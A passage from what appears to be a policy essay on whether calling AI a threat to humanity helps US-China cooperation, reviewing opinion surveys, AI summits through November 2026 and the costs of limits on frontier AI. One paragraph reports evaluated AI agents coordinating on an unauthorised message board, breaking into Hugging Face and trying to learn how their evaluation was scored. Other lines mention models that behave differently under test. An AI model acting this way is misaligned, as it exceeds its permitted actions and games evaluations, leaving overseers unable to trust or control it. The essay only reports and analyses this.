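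People who are worried may also do nothing about it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people were not simply rejecting messages about very large dangers.

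Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and public communication, and they wrote the paper to show campaigners how to mobilise people for AI regulation. This doesn't obviously bias them against warnings of extinction, since they take that risk seriously and would presumably have been glad to find that such warnings worked. The method is a bigger limitation. It ranks messages against one another, and a message can come last and still persuade people. It also records what people expect would move them to act, which may not be what does. The researchers were interested in pressure for regulation in general, and a campaign that wins over parents worried about chatbots will not necessarily produce support for a treaty with China.

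They offer three psychological explanations for why existential risk fared poorly: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. They argue that nuclear war was different because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities.

Experiments at the University of Strathclyde cast some doubt on the explanation about death. McGillen's doctoral thesis, *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies* (2021), tested how fear affects whether people accept something as a security threat and support measures against it. In this research, "existential fear" means fear caused by thinking about one's own death, rather than fear of human extinction. McGillen expected existential fear to matter, but it had no effect.

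A more ordinary fear of the threat did matter. Appeals were most effective when they frightened people and then reduced the fear. Those that left people frightened were associated with more defensive reactions, such as dismissing the message, and with less support for action. McGillen studied security threats in general, so the result may not carry over to AI. If it does, a warning about AI will work better when it comes with a believable remedy. That remedy could be an international agreement, but it could also be a promise that America will win the race, which is easier to explain and does not require trusting China.

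### People who fear AI and support military AI

The claim that describing AI as a threat to all humanity leads states to cooperate assumes that people who see AI as dangerous will want to restrain it. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, expected this to hold for military AI but found the opposite. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan and six in Europe. Respondents judged whether six military uses of AI were appropriate, from analysing satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

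People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. Each additional point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, also on a seven-point scale, after controlling for people's views on AI's benefits, the use of force and several other matters. This implies a difference of about 0.6 points between the people who saw the least risk and those who saw the most. Perceived benefits had a much stronger association with support, at 0.45 points per point.

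This correlation can't show that fear of AI makes anyone favour military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is powerful and expect other states to build it may conclude, as in an arms race, that their own military needs it too. Or people who rate AI as very risky may think it is very important, and so also see great promise in it. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

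Their other results give the arms-race explanation only mixed support. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, which fits that explanation. But distrust of China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. People with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI, although the researchers had expected them to see less need for it. Some people may give high ratings to almost everything, which would help explain why perceived benefits, perceived risks and confidence in international rules were all associated with greater support.

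The risk scale also combines unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence, so a high score may mostly reflect worry about jobs.

These findings seem to conflict with Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, in which a text about danger reduced support for military investment. People may respond differently depending on where they think the danger comes from, which could explain the conflict. Musk's warning was about the race itself, so readers would see more military AI as part of the problem. Someone who fears AI in general may think it would be even worse in the hands of an enemy. If so, campaigners who want restraint would do better to explain the dangers of racing than the dangers of AI in general.

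### Who wants international rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested directly whether people prefer international regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

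Across all seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points and international to national regulation by about 3 points. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation. The exceptions were the two countries whose agreement matters most. People in China preferred national regulation, and people in the United States had no clear preference.

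A lack of concern about AI does not explain this, at least for Americans, who had one of the strongest preferences for safety. General support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg think people's preferences reflect their country's competitive position, as researchers have found for trade and the environment. Citizens of a leading country may feel they have more to lose from rules made jointly with others. The survey covered only seven countries, so this is an interpretation rather than a tested result, but it fits the ozone and climate negotiations, in which countries mostly supported limits that suited them.

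One result is more encouraging for the claim about AI. Respondents' preference for international rules was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace, perhaps because the effects of military AI most obviously cross borders. However, the researchers did not test shared-threat framing. Everyone read a balanced account of risks and benefits, and respondents could favor rules at the "international level" without considering which rival would be involved, what their own country would give up, or how cheating would be detected.

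### What Americans tell pollsters

When asked directly, most Americans accept that AI could threaten humanity. In July 2023, 70 percent of 1,001 voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares this with a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, of whom about 40 percent agreed.

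The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026, found even broader support for keeping AI under control. Eighty-four percent said that Congress should ensure that somebody addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82 percent said that companies should not build AI smarter than people until they can show that they can control it. The institute campaigns for regulation, and statements like these are easy to agree with when they mention no drawbacks. Support for federal oversight also varied with the wording, from 59 to 78 percent across eight versions of the question, and was lowest for the version about national-security testing.

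Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 people in which 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. The same share, 72 percent, rated their concern about China becoming the leader at 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry is about China in general rather than about AI.

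Support for US leadership in AI looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), but the two surveys used different scales, so this doesn't show that opinion has changed. Of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider leadership important (54 percent compared with 34 percent). Only 12 percent of adults thought the United States was ahead of China, while 36 percent thought China was ahead.

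Older Americans seem both more worried about AI and more eager to win the race. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, against 41 percent of those under 35. In Pew's survey, the share who thought American leadership very or extremely important also rose with age, from 26 percent of adults under 30 to 56 percent of those 65 and over. The two surveys polled different people, and older Americans may have other reasons for both views, but the pattern is hard to square with the idea that people who fear AI will lose interest in beating China.

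Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters preferred stricter AI rules even if America might lose its lead. Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) describes a similar result from a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members have their own reasons to want AI regulated.

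If voters mean this, a president who limited American AI would face less opposition at home than politicians' talk of a race suggests. But respondents were choosing rules for their own country, whether or not China adopted any. In the two-state example, that amounts to holding back while the rival races, which is the worst choice under both estimates. Either respondents think racing is much more dangerous than the example assumes, or they hadn't thought much about what losing the lead would involve, and we can't tell which from the polls.

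### Students in Beijing

Much less is known about Chinese opinion. *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which train many of China's future leaders. Seventeen percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64 percent disagreed. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Eighty percent expected AI to do more good than harm.

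Yet 61 percent disagreed that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Most of these students saw a need for cooperation, although few feared for humanity. If that is typical, people can want cooperation without believing that AI threatens humanity, and Chinese officials might respond better to talk of accidents, misuse or stability than to warnings of extinction. However, seeing a need for cooperation doesn't always mean supporting limits. Only 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, and 43 percent opposed it. A year earlier, YouGov had found that 58 to 61 percent of Americans supported a pause.

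Corvino and Li warn that students at two elite universities do not represent China's population. The students also had to give their WeChat identities to be paid, and some may have avoided answers that the authorities would dislike. This possibility matters most for the question about cooperation, because the majority's answer matched the government's position.

### From opinion to a treaty

Even a large and sincere majority for cooperation might not produce an agreement. Politicians can ignore what most voters want if few of them will choose a candidate based on it, and AI has ranked low among public concerns. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans, harm from AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of 15 global risks. In June 2025 Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland.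 Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. This may be changing, as 74 percent of American voters in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) expected AI to become a more important political issue.

Any effect on public opinion may also not last long enough to influence a treaty. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. Zhang and Dafoe asked their questions immediately after people had read the texts, so nobody knows whether the one effect they found lasted until the next day. The effects of a single message often fade quickly, and outside an experiment people who read a warning about AI will soon hear someone say that China must not win the AI race. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing opinion articles and videos, which other researchers had found more effective. A sustained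 campaign or a real accident might also change opinion more than a paragraph in a survey can.

The people who would negotiate an agreement rarely answer surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg looked separately at respondents with high incomes, a good education and professional or managerial jobs. This group favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other respondents did, and did not differ significantly on international regulation. If officials resemble this group, polls of the general public will overstate officials' support for caution. But few managers have received an intelligence briefing on a rival's AI programme, and officials who have may respond to a warning in ways that no public survey could predict.

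There is still less survey data from China than from the United States, although the two international studies together surveyed about 3,000 people in China. Neither study tested whether describing AI as a threat to all humanity changes Chinese opinion. The experiments that varied the description took place in the United States and Britain. A similar experiment in China would be worth running, but Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out of office, so how relevant the results are to the government's decisions would depend on how closely those leaders follow public opinion.

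## What AI diplomacy has produced so far

Governments have been discussing the dangers of advanced AI with one another since 2023. By early December 2026, they had issued several joint statements and set up regular talks, but neither the United States nor China had publicly promised the other that it would limit frontier AI, the most capable general systems.

| Date | Step | Degree of cooperation |
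|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joint statement |
| May 2024 | US-China talks in Geneva | One meeting, with no sequel |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Joint statement, plus voluntary promises by companies |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions | Joint statement |
| February 2025 | Paris summit | Joint statement without the United States or Britain |
| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Regular talks |
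| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | Joint statement |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Spoken understandings on AI |

### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023. Less than six months later, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Because rivals signed this declaration after the public warning, Bletchley is probably the best evidence from AI diplomacy that describing a shared threat helps states cooperate. But the declaration required no specific action. On the second day, a smaller group of governments,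 without China, agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

Companies made more precise promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. However, each company chooses its own level and faces no set penalty for ignoring it. China's government attended the ministerial meeting but did not sign the ministers' statement.

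At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes his speech as an example of language that treats AI development as a race. Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

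Campaigners responded by asking governments to do more. In September 2025, over 200 prominent people called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that no AI system or developer may cross. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports building it. By early December 2026, governments had not announced either kind of agreement.

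At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that listed voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

Support for these statements therefore widened as their language became milder. Later hosts may have invited more countries and preferred other subjects, so this doesn't show that alarming language deters governments from signing. But it also gives no sign that such language persuades them to sign.

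The United Nations has gone a little further than the summits. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and one other country voted against them. China has started its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), it began in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

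One binding treaty on AI exists, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024. It concerns human rights and democracy, exempts national security, and does not limit how capable an AI system may be.

### The first talks between Washington and Beijing

President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2023 to discuss the risks of AI. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese wanted to talk about American export controls on chips, according to NewsTimes' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026). Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but they never held another.

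In November 2024, at their last meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this statement was not a formal agreement. It also committed the United States to nothing new, because published US nuclear policy had required human control since 2022.

### The Beijing summit and the July break-in

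Talks resumed under President Trump. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and senior people in both countries became more worried about AI. Trump visited Beijing a month later. Before the trip, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) pointed out that each country had an interest in stopping the other from using AI against it and in keeping "rogue systems" from getting loose.

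Trump told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails." When they asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026). China's foreign ministry spokesman was more definite, saying the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between governments (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*).

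In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The agents had acted outside their developer's control, though the incident was far less serious than the catastrophe that Hinton describes.

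People drew different lessons from it. When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that the greater danger was control of AI by a few companies and countries. When his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they had to use an open Chinese model instead.

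### The September agreement

In the weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation of frontier AI in the same weeks, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

Trump dismissed the warnings, calling fears about human survival a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his talks with Xi, he wrote that AI would be a major topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice.

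But his officials had already begun to negotiate. Just before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of the two countries' trade consultations.

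The governments published the result on 25 and 26 September. In the American text, the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a "communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost identical but uses "AI" throughout, although the White House said both sides had agreed on the new term. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the name does not mean that the governments had accepted warnings about superintelligence.

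These count as regular talks on the scale of cooperation, with a channel for emergencies. Neither government's passage on AI mentions a threat to humanity or any limit on its development. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

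Amodei had asked the Security Council for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by ways for countries to verify one another's commitments and then a global alert system. The United States and China chose a two-country version of the alert system, without the ban or the verification.

### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

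Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. At the same gathering he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and to ensure that the technology "always remains under human control", but it attributes no remark on AI to Trump.

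The next day Bessent made a more specific announcement, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement, and Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

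This is weaker evidence of cooperation than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which both governments published. The wording is also loose, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute because a computer recommended them would count as "involved" in the decision.

### What each explanation predicts

The meetings show that rivals who both worry about AI can start talking, but several causes could have brought them together.

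| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Shared-threat framing | Leaders call AI a danger to humanity before they agree, the terms address loss of control, and each side accepts some cost |
| National interest | Leaders justify talks by their own country's safety, and the terms protect each side without slowing its own AI |
| Incidents | Steps follow accidents or alarming new models, and deal with events of that kind |
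| Trade bargaining | Trade officials handle AI, and progress depends on tariff and export deals |

These causes can work together, and the leaders' private conversations may have mattered more than anything they published. Still, the order of events and the terms of the agreements fit some explanations better than others.

### Did shared-threat language lead to the talks?

Biden's government used far more shared-threat language than Trump's has, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration. But it got only a single meeting in Geneva, while Trump, who rejected the language, got a standing dialogue and an incident channel. One would expect the opposite if such language were the main reason states cooperate. The comparison isn't a fair test, because AI was much more capable by 2026 and Trump and Xi met three times in seven months. But it shows that a president can agree to talks while publicly dismissing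 the idea that AI threatens humanity.

Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control, and Roytburg noticed that his words in Washington closely matched those of speakers at the Security Council the day before. But China was already using the phrase in October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative asked developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. Since the phrase stayed the same from 2023 to 2026, it can't explain why talks collapsed in 2024 and revived in 2026.

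There is better evidence that the language affected the agenda. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published ten days before the Washington summit, attributes AI's rise to the top of the leaders' agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. The September warnings cannot have caused the decision to hold a dialogue, because the Chinese foreign ministry had already confirmed it after the Beijing summit. But they may have made it harder for the leaders to meet without announcing something.

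The reaction to those warnings also supports Dong's suspicion that each side would treat talk of a common danger as a trick. Trump said fears about human survival were meant to help China. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Amodei had given them some reason for the accusation, since he argued both that the two countries had to cooperate and that China must not become the dominant AI power. A Chinese official could accept his warnings and still object to his position on China.

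### National interest, incidents and trade

American officials have mostly defended the talks as good for the United States. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché in Beijing, who called dialogue "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". She argued that talking lets Washington see where China is going, what has worked and what has failed. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade a sceptical Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials who read it a good reason to reveal less.

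Bessent's public remarks are also consistent with national interest. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Within about two weeks he proposed the incident channel.

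A state that cares only about itself can still want a channel for explaining AI incidents to a rival, and it can have one without slowing its own research. If a Chinese AI system escaped its operators and shut down an American bank, Washington might take it for an attack. Both governments would be safer if Beijing could quickly explain what had happened. Bessent has said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In his November speech he also spoke of "shared risks", but the terms he described did not require either country to give up any capability.

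Incidents explain the subject of the September agreement better than national interest alone, which was just as strong in 2024. Mythos appeared a month before the Beijing summit, and the Hugging Face break-in happened two months before the two governments agreed to report incidents. The timing suggests a link, but Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue before the break-in, and nobody involved has said publicly that the break-in led to the reporting channel.

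Incidents also complicate the claim about framing, because a break-in by hundreds of agents gives leaders new evidence however people describe it, as the discovery of the ozone hole did in 1985. It can also make warnings about loss of control more believable. If leaders respond to such evidence, campaigners may achieve more by getting incidents investigated and published than by describing the danger in stronger words.

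Trade bargaining fits the timing and the people involved. The Treasury secretary negotiated on AI for the United States, and he met China's vice premier who handles trade with the United States. The White House announced the Beijing summit in May under the title "Historic Deals with China". CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interpreted Xi's talk of "strategic stability" there as an effort to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. By November the two countries had agreed to seek lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

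The record does not fit a simple exchange of AI talks for trade favours, even though announcing an AI dialogue at a summit of this kind costs neither country any revenue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Xi wanted looser chip controls and that the United States tightened them just before Shenzhen. The AI talks continued anyway. Trade probably explains why the leaders kept meeting, and incidents probably explain why AI was on the agenda. National interest explains why the agreement went no further than talks and warnings. Describing AI as a shared threat played a modest part, mainly in September, when it seems to have made it harder to do nothing.

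### The same words for different dangers

Governments that use similar language about AI may not mean the same danger. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) analysed official texts on AI from the United States, the EU and China between 2023 and 2025. They built a network of important terms, linking those that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. They then measured which terms had the most links, which were linked to other well-connected terms, and which were most closely associated with "safety".

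All three governments wrote about safety, risk and accountability, but the words around "safety" differed.

| | Most connected term | Closest terms to "safety" | Terms at the centre of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | High risk | Health, security | Conformity assessment, notified bodies |
| United States | Risk | Robustness, reliability | Education, employment, finance |
| China | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability, testing | Generated content, labelling |

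Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of society's infrastructure. They argue that even when the three agree on values, they fail to coordinate because each is governing a different thing. For example, when asking whether a system is safe, a European official wants to see its certificate, while a Chinese official may want to know whether its output could cause unrest.

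The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and reports of the Shenzhen meeting translated it differently. Xinhua's English account said Xi warned of AI's "safety risks", while EconoTimes wrote of "security risks". An American negotiator would prepare quite differently for a discussion of safety than for one of security.

The study has limits as evidence about a treaty. It compares different kinds of document, including a European law, an American executive order and a Chinese diplomatic initiative, so some of the differences may come from the type of text. Most of the rules concern ordinary products and services, and two governments can disagree about how to label generated images and still want to stop an AI system from escaping. Guo and Zhang also drew their hypotheses from earlier scholarship on the three systems, so it isn't surprising that the networks look roughly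 as expected.

The Geneva talks are better evidence of the problem, because the negotiators arrived with different dangers in mind and left without setting a date for a second round. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, made a similar point in October 2026. He said AI was not ready for arms control because the two countries perceive the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. China Daily reported his remarks in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

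### Race language as an argument against rules

In the United States, talk of a race with China has become an argument against regulating AI at all. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the country would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition".

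Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first and asks whether giving up AI rules would protect it. That would require three things. A lead gained by moving fast would have to last, but the gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. Rules would have to slow companies down a great deal, but Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. And a faster, less regulated country would have to be safer, but it would be more exposed to cyberattacks, to biological weapons made with AI's help, and eventually to systems nobody can control. If every country gives up rules for this reason, all end up with fewer safeguards and none with a lasting lead. Abiri calls this mutually assured deregulation.

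The point about short-lived leads can support the opposite policy. If China is only months behind, an American company that pauses for a year may lose its lead, and officials who fear that will be more reluctant to slow down. Abiri's answer depends on the claim that good rules cause little delay. That may be true of safety tests and incident reports, but it cannot be true of a limit on training the largest models, which is meant to slow development.

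Abiri also thinks the race argument survives because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If so, the race language may be more an excuse for resisting regulation than a cause of it, and companies would resist even without it. The events of September 2026 complicate this account. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which undercuts the claim that no company can leave the race. Trump kept using the race language after several of the industry's leaders had asked for regulation.

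National-security framing has not stopped the two governments from talking, since Bessent used it while arranging the talks. Its effect seems to come later, when negotiators decide what to offer. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, recommends pairing "targeted dialogue" with "maximum pressure". A government following that advice could agree to share safety tests, but a mutual slowdown would relieve the pressure that government is trying to apply.

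### The case for starting small

Defenders of the talks would say that it is too soon to expect more. Cold War arms control also began with talks and a hotline. The hotline was set up in 1963, and leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Eight months later they signed their first agreements limiting missiles and missile defences.

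The 1971 agreement is a close precedent for the AI incident channel because it dealt with accidents without requiring either side to disarm. It could work between governments that distrusted each other because neither wanted to start a war by mistake. Specialists who spoke at the Brookings Institution in October 2026 had similarly practical hopes for AI. Kyle Chan suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. He thought official talks mattered even if they achieved little at first, because Chinese officials need a "green light from the top" before they can engage.

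Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unrestrained competition. Engineers from both countries could compare ways to test for loss of control, or to examine systems that behave differently when they detect a test. The talks might then lead each country to make its own AI safer without having to trust the other or promise it anything.

Cold War arms control was slow. Nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on missiles, and another fifteen before the 1987 missile treaty and its inspections. During that time, nuclear arsenals grew enormously, and people were lucky to survive several false alarms. At the pace of Cold War arms control, an AI dialogue that began in 2026 would lead to limits in 2035 and inspections in 2050, which offers little reassurance to anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years.

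The comparison also relies on a hotline that happened to come before a success. Many official channels, like the Geneva talks, produce no results. Some fail when governments need them most. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

A government that used the incident channel to report a serious failure at one of its own companies would embarrass itself and reveal a weakness to its rival. Because reporting would hurt the government in these ways, it would be better evidence that the government really fears losing control of AI than any statement about humanity. An honest warning could therefore give a doubtful rival some of the confidence it needs to cooperate in an assurance game. But a government that expects the other side to exploit its failures, as Chu's remarks suggest it might,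 has a reason to keep quiet.

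## Who would gain and lose from limits on AI, and how many must agree

A channel for reporting AI incidents requires each government to accept some embarrassment and reveal a few secrets. A limit on frontier AI would require much greater sacrifices, mostly from the companies and the country that are ahead.

### Companies and investors

Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at about $50 billion earlier that month. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two companies' combined revenue rose from a rate of $30 billion a year to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts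 the value of each company at about $1.2 trillion, which investors would hardly pay if they expected the company to stop growing.

Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. It expects $451.6 billion of this to fall due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its current revenue. If a treaty stopped it from training larger models, it might still owe much of the money.

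Under most proposed limits, a company could go on selling its existing models, but it might have to charge less for them. The research group Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies had to stop improving their models while everyone else could catch up, customers could soon get a similar product for little more than the cost of running it. A leading company might therefore oppose that kind of limit but welcome one that kept every company where it was, since that would protect it from competition.

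Some people would gain from limits even if AI never escaped control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect support from people who worry more about mass unemployment or misuse than about losing control of AI. But they admit that their draft treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets and would mean giving up America's technological lead.

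### Why a freeze favours the leader

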